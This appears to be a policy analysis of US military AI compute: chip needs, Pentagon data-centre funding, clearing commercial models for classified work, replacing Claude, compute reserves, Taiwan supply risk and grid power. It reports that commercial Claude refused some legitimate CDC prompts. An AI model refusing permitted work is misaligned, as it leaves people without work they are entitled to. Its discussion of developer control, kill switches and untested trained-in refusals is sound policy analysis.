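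Cyber campaigns are the hardest to estimate because an attacker can keep adding agents to target more networks, and has reason to continue as long as the agents find flaws. Ten thousand agents using 10 million tokens a day each would use five times as many tokens as the war's peak day and need about 770 chips. The attacker would also want the best model available, which may well have more active parameters than the one assumed here.

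### Chips for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies are already buying on a scale closer to the large case. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the White House had approved a $9 billion request for advanced AI chips, mainly for the CIA and the National Security Agency. The White House immediately released $800 million in emergency money taken from other agencies. Officials feared that a chip shortage would keep the intelligence agencies from using AI on classified work.

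Much of the $9 billion will go toward the buildings, because Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need liquid cooling and far more electricity than ordinary government computer rooms supply. The newest models reportedly run best on these chips, though Anthropic's Mythos can also run on the previous generation. An agency with older chips might therefore still be able to run Mythos, but with slower answers or fewer users.

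If we also assume that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $50 billion, including chips, $9 billion would buy about 180 megawatts. That is hundreds of times what the war would have needed at its peak, at 30 per cent utilisation. The agencies evidently expect to use AI for much more than targeting in a single campaign.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's own plan is called the AI Arsenal. Stanley described it to Congress as a system of data centres in three tiers:

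- Tier 1 centres, of more than 100 megawatts, would train the largest models on classified data. They would stand beside new power plants on military bases.
- Tier 2 centres, of more than 10 megawatts, would serve regional commands and intelligence agencies. Staff there could adapt models to local conditions, such as the equipment used in the Pacific or the dialects in intercepted Middle Eastern communications.
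- Tier 3 units, of up to 1 megawatt, would be the movable "data centers in a box" for disconnected forces.

Under the assumptions above, the largest Tier 3 unit could power about 670 chips. That would have met the war's peak demand if the chips ran at 30 per cent utilisation, but not at 5 per cent. The smallest Tier 1 centre could power about 67,000 chips. It would be a tenth of the size of the largest commercial sites, so it would not by itself end the Pentagon's reliance on developers to train frontier models.

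The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal in fiscal 2027. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the money would pay for secure data centres built simultaneously at several sites, and for their first chips and supercomputers. At $50 billion a gigawatt, it would buy about 590 megawatts, and probably less because hardened buildings cost more. That would be enough for the large case at 30 per cent utilisation, but for less than a third of it at 5 per cent.

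How well the Pentagon uses its chips therefore matters about as much as how many it buys. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) similarly calls the present "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips inefficient. Pooling them would help to fill batches. But Tiers 2 and 3 would scatter many chips again so that units could keep working after an attack or a severed cable. Scattered chips will spend more time idle, though the added resilience may justify this in a war with China.

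Stanley says new sites normally take three to five years, so the Pentagon also plans to use capacity that industry already has. The AI Arsenal would therefore increase the military's dependence on private data centres for the next few years before reducing it.

### What Congress has done with the request

Congress has not approved the money and probably won't in the form the Pentagon chose. The budget overview requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The largest line, $29.5 billion, matches the figure for the AI Arsenal. The other two, $12.3 billion and $4.2 billion, would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. All $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass by reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

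Republicans doubted the package from early on. In June, senators from the party said Congress was unlikely to pass another such bill (Defense One, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and added language to their defence bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026). By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

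Senate appropriators saved part of the package in November by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* does not list AI infrastructure among the priorities for regular funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that about $56 billion of the money moved is for multiyear munitions contracts ($40.6 billion), missile defence ($9.4 billion) and the F-35 fighter ($5.7 billion). That leaves at most $13 billion, less than half of what the AI Arsenal needs.

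In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objects to the method of payment. It argues that one-off sums do not give industry a steady reason to invest, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The first argument also has some force for data centres, because chips go out of date within a few years and someone has to pay for replacements.

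The Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. Adam Smith, who is expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold total defence spending to $1 trillion, and analysts think reconciliation will probably have no chance once the new Congress sits in January (Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*). A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says he will keep pushing for the $350 billion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has conceded that without it "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast" (Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*).

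Meanwhile the Army is trying a route that needs little public money. In November it offered private companies long leases on land at nine bases for data centres, and it will consider only bids that include a power supply (Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The power plants must be able to supply the base within an hour of a grid failure and for at least 14 days. But the Army has not committed to buying any computing from the sites, according to a Russian technology report, *Армия США объявила о плане создания центров обработки данных для искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Unless it signs further contracts, it will have secured emergency electricity for its bases, but the computing will go to other customers.

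## Preparing commercial AI for classified wartime work

US rules confine classified work to dedicated sites that the government controls. Before a commercial data centre can take on such work, officials have to approve the company, the building, the staff and the model, and engineers have to connect the model to military data. This can take months, even if the data centre has many times the chips that the Iran war needed. If preparation starts only when a war does, the spare chips will keep serving civilian customers for much of the fighting.

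### From a commercial site to a classified network

The company's own clearance can be the slowest step. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, a defence security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects. Claude also needed approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. It received that approval in June 2025, up to Impact Level 5, which does not cover classified data.

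Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University, describes how classified data centres differ from commercial ones in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an opinion article reposted by QOSHE. Classified centres are physically separated from commercial networks, usually stand on military bases, and employ only US citizens. Commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and often have weaker physical security. To convert a commercial site, the operator would have to replace or screen its staff, tighten access to the building and disconnect the machines from the internet. Disconnecting them is quick, but ordinary cloud software often relies on the internet to fetch updates and report faults, so the operator also needs software that works offline.

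Moving the weights is comparatively easy, since the trillion-parameter model assumed earlier would fit on a portable drive. Technicians still have to check that nobody has altered the file and bring it in without creating a way for secrets to leak. Having suitable chips at the destination matters more. Lehane (2026), a letter to congressional leaders from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gives the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national-security research because it already had a supercomputer, Venado.

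A model built for the public may also refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Military users get a separate version, Claude Gov. Even a suitable model has limited use until engineers connect it to the military's maps, databases and messages, and each connection needs rules about which users may see which data.

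Each time Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, the cloud companies and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations before they approved it for operations. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with set baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. They have to be repeated for every update, because Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one that completely replaces it. The January memorandum's 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time to look for rare faults.

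Each small installation for a unit that loses contact with headquarters adds work, because it needs its own copy of the weights and cleared staff to maintain it. Someone also has to deliver each new version by hand or send it when communications are good, so neighbouring units may end up running different models. An enemy could also capture the machine. Losing an open model that way would matter little, but if the machine held a closed frontier model and its encryption failed, the enemy could run that model from then on. The military therefore has a reason to send open or weaker models to the front even where the hardware could run better ones.

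### Who can change or stop a deployed model

Anthropic restrains users of its commercial service in three ways. It trains Claude to decline some requests, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the training is the only technical restraint that still works. The monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Anthropic can enforce its usage policy only through the contract.

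The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic had told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had warned in writing that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government has since dropped that claim.

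A developer has far more power over a model before delivery than after it. In a parallel case under a different statute, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides how Anthropic could affect its models before delivery, after delivery and through updates. It ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority treated training restrictions into a model as a way to "manipulate" the product, whatever the developer's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

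The point about updates is technically weaker than the one about training, because an update is a whole new model that the Pentagon can test and decline to install. With training, testers can try only a sample of the requests that users will make, so a trained-in refusal could go unnoticed until it occurs during an operation. That is true of every closed model, though, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

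Control also depends on whose machines the model runs on:

| | Developer's ordinary cloud service | Contractor's classified cloud | Copy on the government's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The developer, at any time | The developer, by supplying a new version that the Pentagon accepts | The same, plus the government if it has the weights, the skills and the right to retrain |
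| Who can stop it | The developer or the cloud operator | The cloud operator or the Pentagon | The government |
| What the developer can see | Potentially, users' requests | Only what the customer shares | Only what the customer shares |

A contractor is unlikely to cut off a classified cloud suddenly, because it would be breaching its contract from inside a government-controlled site. Running a copy of the model on the government's own machines removes the remaining risk. Neither arrangement gives the military future models, so a developer can still put pressure on the Pentagon by withholding them.

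### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon stopped using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its use, and the removal is the best available measure of how long it takes to replace a model. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed at most six months for it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to take Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using them, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A spokesperson confirmed this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed.

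OpenAI, Google and xAI already held Pentagon contracts, and xAI won approval for classified settings in the same week as Hegseth's order, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But the Pentagon was still testing models from all three companies in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

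Some of the delay was deliberate. In March, staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up a tool they thought better than its rivals (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Military Times, 2026). A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle.

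The remaining work was engineering. Inside the Maven Smart System, the replacements had to take over Claude's intelligence and targeting work with the same data, including the one-page briefs that officials compiled for their superiors. They also had to work with the prompts and workflows that Palantir had built with Anthropic's tools. Two models may format their answers to the same prompt differently, and the next program in the chain may then fail to read the new format. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. The Pentagon has released little about how the companies adapted their models. Vincent's report calls the new models "military-tuned" but doesn't explain the tuning.

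Officials and users disagree about when Maven itself switched from Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the total transition was done. The BBC's sources said the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran in the last week of September. Several of them described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, though much of the use they reported could fall within the remaining 10 per cent. Michael had a deadline to defend, and some of the sources were contractors who may have liked Claude. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, took the delay as evidence that such models are "not just plug and play".

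There is little public evidence on cost. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, called the cost "substantial" but gave no figure. He also estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The Pentagon took less time than that, probably because it kept Maven and changed only the model inside it.

The accounts of lost function are anecdotal. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The models may have improved in those six months, and the users may have adapted. A fair comparison would require running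 the same tasks on each model and measuring accuracy and time.

The seven-month transition is only a rough guide to how long another would take. The Pentagon might have finished sooner if its staff had wanted the change. But Claude kept running throughout, so the Pentagon could move one workflow at a time during a war. If Claude had failed or become unsafe to use, everyone who depended on it would have had to go back to Excel at once.

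### Proposals for a computing reserve

Several proposals would get the slow work done in peacetime. The precedent they cite most often is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines contract to provide aircraft and crews in an emergency in return for access to the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The Pentagon can call up the fleet in three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilisation. It has called up aircraft for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. The airlines keep operating their own aircraft, so the military gets a working service as well as the planes.

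The White House's National Science and Technology Council applied the idea to computing in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The report built on a consortium that lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers from March 2020. The consortium set up its procedures within a week, grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. The Council wanted a permanent office to sign agreements with computer owners in advance, define what would trigger the reserve, and hold at least one exercise a year. It also wanted about 20 per cent more computing capacity than agencies normally need, with the extra used for ordinary work between emergencies.

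As designed, the reserve suits scientific research better than military work, because users would submit proposals for review and plan to publish their results, data and code. The National Science and Technology Council called the consortium's restriction to fundamental research inadequate for many important uses, including defence.

In August 2024 a federally funded research institute tested the plan in a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imagined emergency. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe how 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, worked through a natural-gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The participants thought that agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing computers fairly quickly, but that getting legal authority to share them could take months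 even in a crisis and might require a new law or a presidential order. The exercise involved no war and left private industry for later, so it offers little evidence of how a cloud company would respond. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the reserve remains a pilot programme office, though its members include the Defense Department and the Army.

Three proposals from 2026 concern AI for national security and differ mainly over who would own the chips. In his letter, Lehane asks for dedicated computing under government control and compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. OpenAI would benefit, since the government would need frontier models to run on that computing. The Strategic Compute Reserve, which the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed in August, would keep the data centres privately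 owned. The Pentagon would negotiate access beforehand, and the sites would be secure and certified in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in war. Carroll goes further and would let classified work run on ordinary commercial chips in an emergency, using software instead of physical separation to isolate it.

### Whether a reserve would work

Unlike stored oil, stockpiled chips lose value over time. Carroll warns that a government stockpiling chips would also bid against commercial buyers for hardware already in short supply. At the earlier assumed cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt reserve would tie up $5 billion in buildings and equipment. Renting the machines to civilians in peacetime would reduce the Pentagon's cost to the extra security and a fee for the right to interrupt civilian use.

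Cloud companies have less reason than airlines to accept such a bargain. The Pentagon's shared cloud contract is capped at $9 billion, while Carroll puts spending on AI hardware in 2025 at about $320 billion. A company whose data centres are full doesn't need the Pentagon's peacetime business. Security is a further deterrent, because companies that protect themselves against China's best state hackers risk falling behind rivals that don't, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP wants the government to offer help with energy and permits in exchange for stronger security. Data centre builders often lack electricity and permits, so this help could be worth more to them than a fee.

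How much service civilians would lose depends on the size of the war. Military demand at the peak of the Iran war would have displaced hardly any civilian users, while agents for three million military users could fill more than two of today's largest sites. The companies could reduce the disruption by choosing in advance which customers to interrupt. Training runs are better candidates than hospitals or payments companies because a developer can pause a run and resume it later from a saved copy. Even a planned diversion disrupts other work; the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that the COVID-19 consortium delayed other research. A site committed to wartime conversion also becomes a more attractive target, and any civilian customers still using it would share the risk.

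The case is weakest on whether classified data would be safe on shared machines. Carroll points out that Google Cloud already uses software controls to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. She concedes that such controls are not foolproof, but argues that faster access to chips may be worth the risk in a crisis. However, classified data attracts much more determined attackers, and software barriers have failed before. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's memory. AI models that can break into hardened networks increase the risk. Moving all civilian customers out of a hall before the military moves in would avoid most of the sharing, but would cause more disruption. The operator would still need staff with security clearances, and would have to wipe or destroy some equipment before the civilian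 customers returned.

The speed of activation would depend almost entirely on preparation. Even with agreements signed, staff cleared and the site certified, the operator would have to move its customers out, disconnect the hall, join it to a military network and load a tested model. A well-rehearsed site might do this in days, though that is an untested guess. An unprepared site could need a year or more. The government could send the site's owner a priority-rated order, which a company must by law fill before its other orders, but that would not clear the staff or certify the building. Even a prepared site would not stay ready as new chips and models arrived, and the yearly exercise in the 2021 plan would be too infrequent because developers replace their models every few months.

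## Chips, power and data centres in a major war

Data centres need working chips and steady electricity, however good their security. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and rehearses taking by force, and much of the new demand for electricity falls on grids that also supply arms factories. If chip supplies stopped, installed machines would keep running but capacity would stop growing, whereas a missile strike or blackout would shut down machines already in use.

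### From chip design to a powered building

American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Engineers in California could keep designing chips during a war in Asia, but they fit each design to one factory's process, and redoing the work needed to move it to another manufacturer usually takes a year or more.

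Factories called fabs print chip designs onto silicon wafers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nobody knows how long it would take to replace TSMC. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate of 20 months for other companies to catch up, and another in which world output of processors stays at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate looks optimistic for wartime, when every manufacturer would be ordering the same machines. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

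TSMC's plants in Arizona are the nearest substitute. The first has produced chips in high volume since late 2024, and the second should do so in the second half of 2027, according to the market researcher TrendForce. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion and 12 plants (Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). TSMC gave no timetable for the newest fabs and said that the pace would depend on demand (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Arizona will have about 30 per cent of TSMC's most advanced capacity once the company finishes the fabs it has announced (City of Phoenix, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*).

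After a wafer is made, its chips need a further step called advanced packaging before they can be used for AI. TSMC joins the processor to its memory on a thin layer of silicon with very short, dense wiring. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's capacity for this in 2025. In January 2026 TSMC was still seeking permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, so most of the chips it makes there must be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Domino Theory, a publication that covers Taiwan, expects this to continue for several years. Until it ends, the Arizona fabs offer little protection if a war cuts off access to Taiwan.

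Server production is easier to move than chip production. Six Taiwanese companies control more than 90 per cent of AI server production, but they are already building assembly plants in the United States and Mexico.

The last step is to build the data centre and supply it with power, which depends on heavy industry with long lead times. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre needs about 2,700 tons of copper and 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel. Large transformers, which step down the grid's high voltage, used to arrive in less than a year but now take between two years and more than four. China makes over 70 per cent of the world's transformer steel and refines most rare-earth elements, so a war with China would lengthen those waits.

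### The memory shortage

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. All three have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and their machines.

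Each new generation of chips makes the problem worse because it uses more high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025.

Ordinary memory is also in short supply. In 2026 TSMC was holding about $1 billion of finished iPhone processors because Apple's assemblers could not get enough memory for the phones (TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*). This happened in peacetime, with every factory working. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, so even a war that spared TSMC could cut the output of AI chips within months if it closed South Korea's ports or airspace.

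### A war or blockade over Taiwan

The world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a war stopped all new chips for a year, capacity would end the year at 38 per cent (1/2.6) of what it would have reached at that growth rate. A six-month halt would leave it at 62 per cent. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions of capacity grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and using that figure instead would give 40 per cent after a year.

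This calculation assumes that no data centre is destroyed, no chips wear out, and no chips are in transit when the war starts. The last assumption is too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips take roughly one or two quarters to go from sale to operation. If three months' worth of chips were on the way, capacity would keep growing for three months and end the year at 49 per cent.

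Some production would also survive. If a share *s* of the expected new capacity still arrives, the result after one year is:

capacity compared with no war = (1 + 1.6 × *s*) ÷ 2.6

| Share of new capacity that still arrives | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% |
| 10 per cent | 45% | 23% |
| 30 per cent | 57% | 40% |

If a war began now, the outcome would be close to the top row, because most chips made in Arizona need to be packaged in Taiwan. It might match the second row if other companies could package those chips and Intel or Samsung could add some of their own. The third row would require something like the finished Arizona complex, with its own packaging plants and enough imported memory.

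The loss would be larger for AI agents, which military staffs increasingly use. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year because newer chips suit the work better. A year without new chips would leave that capacity at 22 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Better software would make up some of the difference, since developers keep finding ways to run the same model with less computation.

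A blockade might do less lasting damage than an invasion. The fabs would survive, and finished chips are light enough to leave by air if aircraft could get through. But Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could halt chip production, and China has used military exercises to rehearse strikes on energy infrastructure and simulate assaults on gas terminals. Production could resume after a blockade ended, though probably not at full output straight away. In an invasion, one side would probably destroy the fabs. Even if China captured them intact, they would soon stop working without foreign engineers, spare parts and software updates. The table's two-year column would then be more relevant, and the disruption could last well beyond two years.

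An estimate published by Insurance Journal (2026) puts the first-year loss of GDP from a war at 6.6 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in China and 23 per cent in South Korea. A recession that deep would reduce some civilian use of AI and free chips for other work. It would also make it harder for developers to raise the money they need to expand.

### What China would lose

A war over Taiwan would slow American AI more than Chinese AI in the short run, because the United States has been adding far more chips. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes chips made in its own factories, which might be able to keep running during the war.

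But the American lead in computing capacity is large enough to survive a long interruption. If American capacity stood still while China's doubled each year, the ratio between them would fall from about 7:1 to 3.6:1 after one year and 1.8:1 after two. The United States would presumably also stop selling AI chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and China would struggle to double its capacity every year with domestic chips alone. In 2025 it made the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, compared with about 4 million for American companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

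China's wider economy is more exposed than its AI industry. Epoch AI traced chips through the goods that contain them and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of semiconductor supplies. Chips also go into cars, phones and factory equipment, which China makes in large quantities.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that Beijing could believe it has limited time to act. If China cut off Taiwan's chips before chip production in Arizona became self-sufficient, it would slow American AI while that still mattered. They add that politics, not AI, will remain the main influence on any decision about Taiwan. The incentive is also weaker because China would suffer enormous harm immediately for an advantage that would take years to arrive. Cutting off the chips would look more attractive to leaders who expected a long contest and believed that they were falling permanently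 behind.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, drones from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It was the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

A large data centre is an easy target because it cannot be moved or hidden, and its generators, cooling equipment and substation often stand outdoors. An attacker can shut down the chips by hitting the power supply, without striking the halls that house them. Even a modest site holds billions of dollars' worth of equipment, within reach of drones that cost a tiny fraction of that.

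In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia led to more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banks, logistics and government operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The accident gave some idea of how many services can depend on one location. Engineers fixed the fault within a day, but a burnt-out data hall would need new servers and perhaps a new transformer, and both could be unobtainable in a war over Taiwan.

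Operators can protect a service by running copies of it elsewhere. Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting systems to the cloud when Russian missiles threatened its command infrastructure, and kept working with little disruption. But the backup has to be outside the enemy's range, as the attack on three sites in two neighbouring countries showed. It also needs spare chips. A fully duplicated system needs twice the hardware, and customers already short of capacity rarely pay for a second set.

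An enemy could attack American data centres through the utilities that serve them, even if its drones, like Iran's, cannot reach Virginia. US officials said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years so that they could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The hackers spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and treats drinking water. The United States has not designated data centres as a critical infrastructure sector, and the American Security Project complains that this leaves no federal agency responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

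Under the generally accepted rule, such a site is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Commercial clouds can meet this test because the Pentagon's main cloud contract relies on the same commercial power and server infrastructure that serves industry.

Iranian state media justified the strikes as a way to investigate whether the sites hosted US military and intelligence work. This is a weak legal defence because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target before striking it. Good evidence of military use would have strengthened Iran's case, but Iran would still have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how much of the indirect harm counts, such as harm to patients when a hospital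 loses its records.

The rule also affects plans for a computing reserve. "Purpose" includes intended future use, so an enemy could argue that a contract to convert a data hall to military use in wartime makes it a lawful target before the military uses it. Putting military work in a separate building would better protect civilian customers next door, in law and in practice.

### Electricity for arms factories and data centres

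CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* estimates the energy that US weapons production would need in a five-year war in the Indo-Pacific, with mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War. It multiplies the weight of each material in a weapon by the energy needed to make that material, then scales the result by the number of weapons. The total is 17.4 petajoules a year, about five times the baseline, compared with the 99,000 petajoules the whole country uses annually.

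Spread evenly over a year, 17.4 petajoules is about 550 megawatts, or roughly half of what one of the largest AI data centres draws. Some of that energy would come from burning gas or coal directly, so electricity demand would be smaller. CSIS considers its total too low because it covers only some weapons and leaves out final assembly. But even a total ten times higher would be far below the demand that developers plan to add.

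The difficulty is getting reliable power to particular places. PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, supplies power to 55 per cent of US titanium production capacity, 50 per cent of aluminium and 31 per cent of steel. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres in the same region, equal to about 30 per cent of its peak demand in summer 2025. PJM's interim chief executive has said meaningful new generating capacity is unlikely before 2032. Gas turbines alone take six or seven years to arrive.

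Factories have closed during past power shortages. When electricity prices tripled in 2022, Century Aluminum shut its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, for a planned 9 to 12 months, but the plant did not restart afterwards. During a winter storm in 2021, the Texas authorities asked Samsung, NXP and Infineon to close their chip plants so that homes could keep their power. The companies lost weeks of production and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of wafers. A data centre whose customers pay well can outbid a smelter, so relying on prices alone would not necessarily get power to the arms industry in wartime.

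CSIS says that data centres, like factories, have little ability to cut their demand in an emergency. This is fair for sites that handle customers' requests all day, but less convincing for training runs, which can be postponed. The CSIS project received funding from the American Gas Foundation, and its recommendations include faster permits for pipelines.

Planned demand is also a poor guide to what companies will build. Developers often propose one project to several utilities. In Ohio, they asked one utility for more than 30,000 megawatts, but the requests fell to about 13,000 when it charged for formal studies, and developers eventually signed contracts for 5,642 (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). If PJM's 48.5 gigawatts shrank by the same proportion, about 9 gigawatts would remain.

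On 20 April 2026, President Trump signed two determinations under the Defense Production Act that authorise the energy secretary to buy equipment, promise future purchases and finance production. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) declares transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the steel for transformer cores essential to national defence. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) covers large energy projects, including site preparation, permitting and early financing. Neither directly requires companies to do anything, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out. A promise to buy can persuade a manufacturer to build a new transformer plant, but the plant would not help in a war that started before it opened.

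Meanwhile, states can slow construction. Less than three months after the determinations, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large sites built by cloud companies. In August Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, removed data centres from the state's fast-track permitting programme and required developers to commit to paying for the infrastructure they need. Both were responding to voters' fear of higher electricity bills. The independent monitor of PJM's electricity market calculated that data centres accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of one auction, including $6.2 billion from sites that did not yet exist. Sofi notes that the auction's price limits distort this estimate and that the estimate mostly assumes a fixed supply of power. The dispute persists because federal regulators oversee the wholesale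 market while states control most retail rates, and neither can settle who pays if a planned data centre never opens.

It is unclear whether power or chips currently limit the industry more. The American Security Project calls power the main constraint and says that about 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that chips are what is in short supply, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Each could be right about different sites. A war over Taiwan would make chips the main constraint, because half-built data centres would have no new chips to run, and some of the pressure on the grid would ease.

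China, by contrast, has enough electricity to run far more AI chips than it has. An Anthropic executive told the Senate that China's grid added 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added.

### The commercial fleet as a reserve

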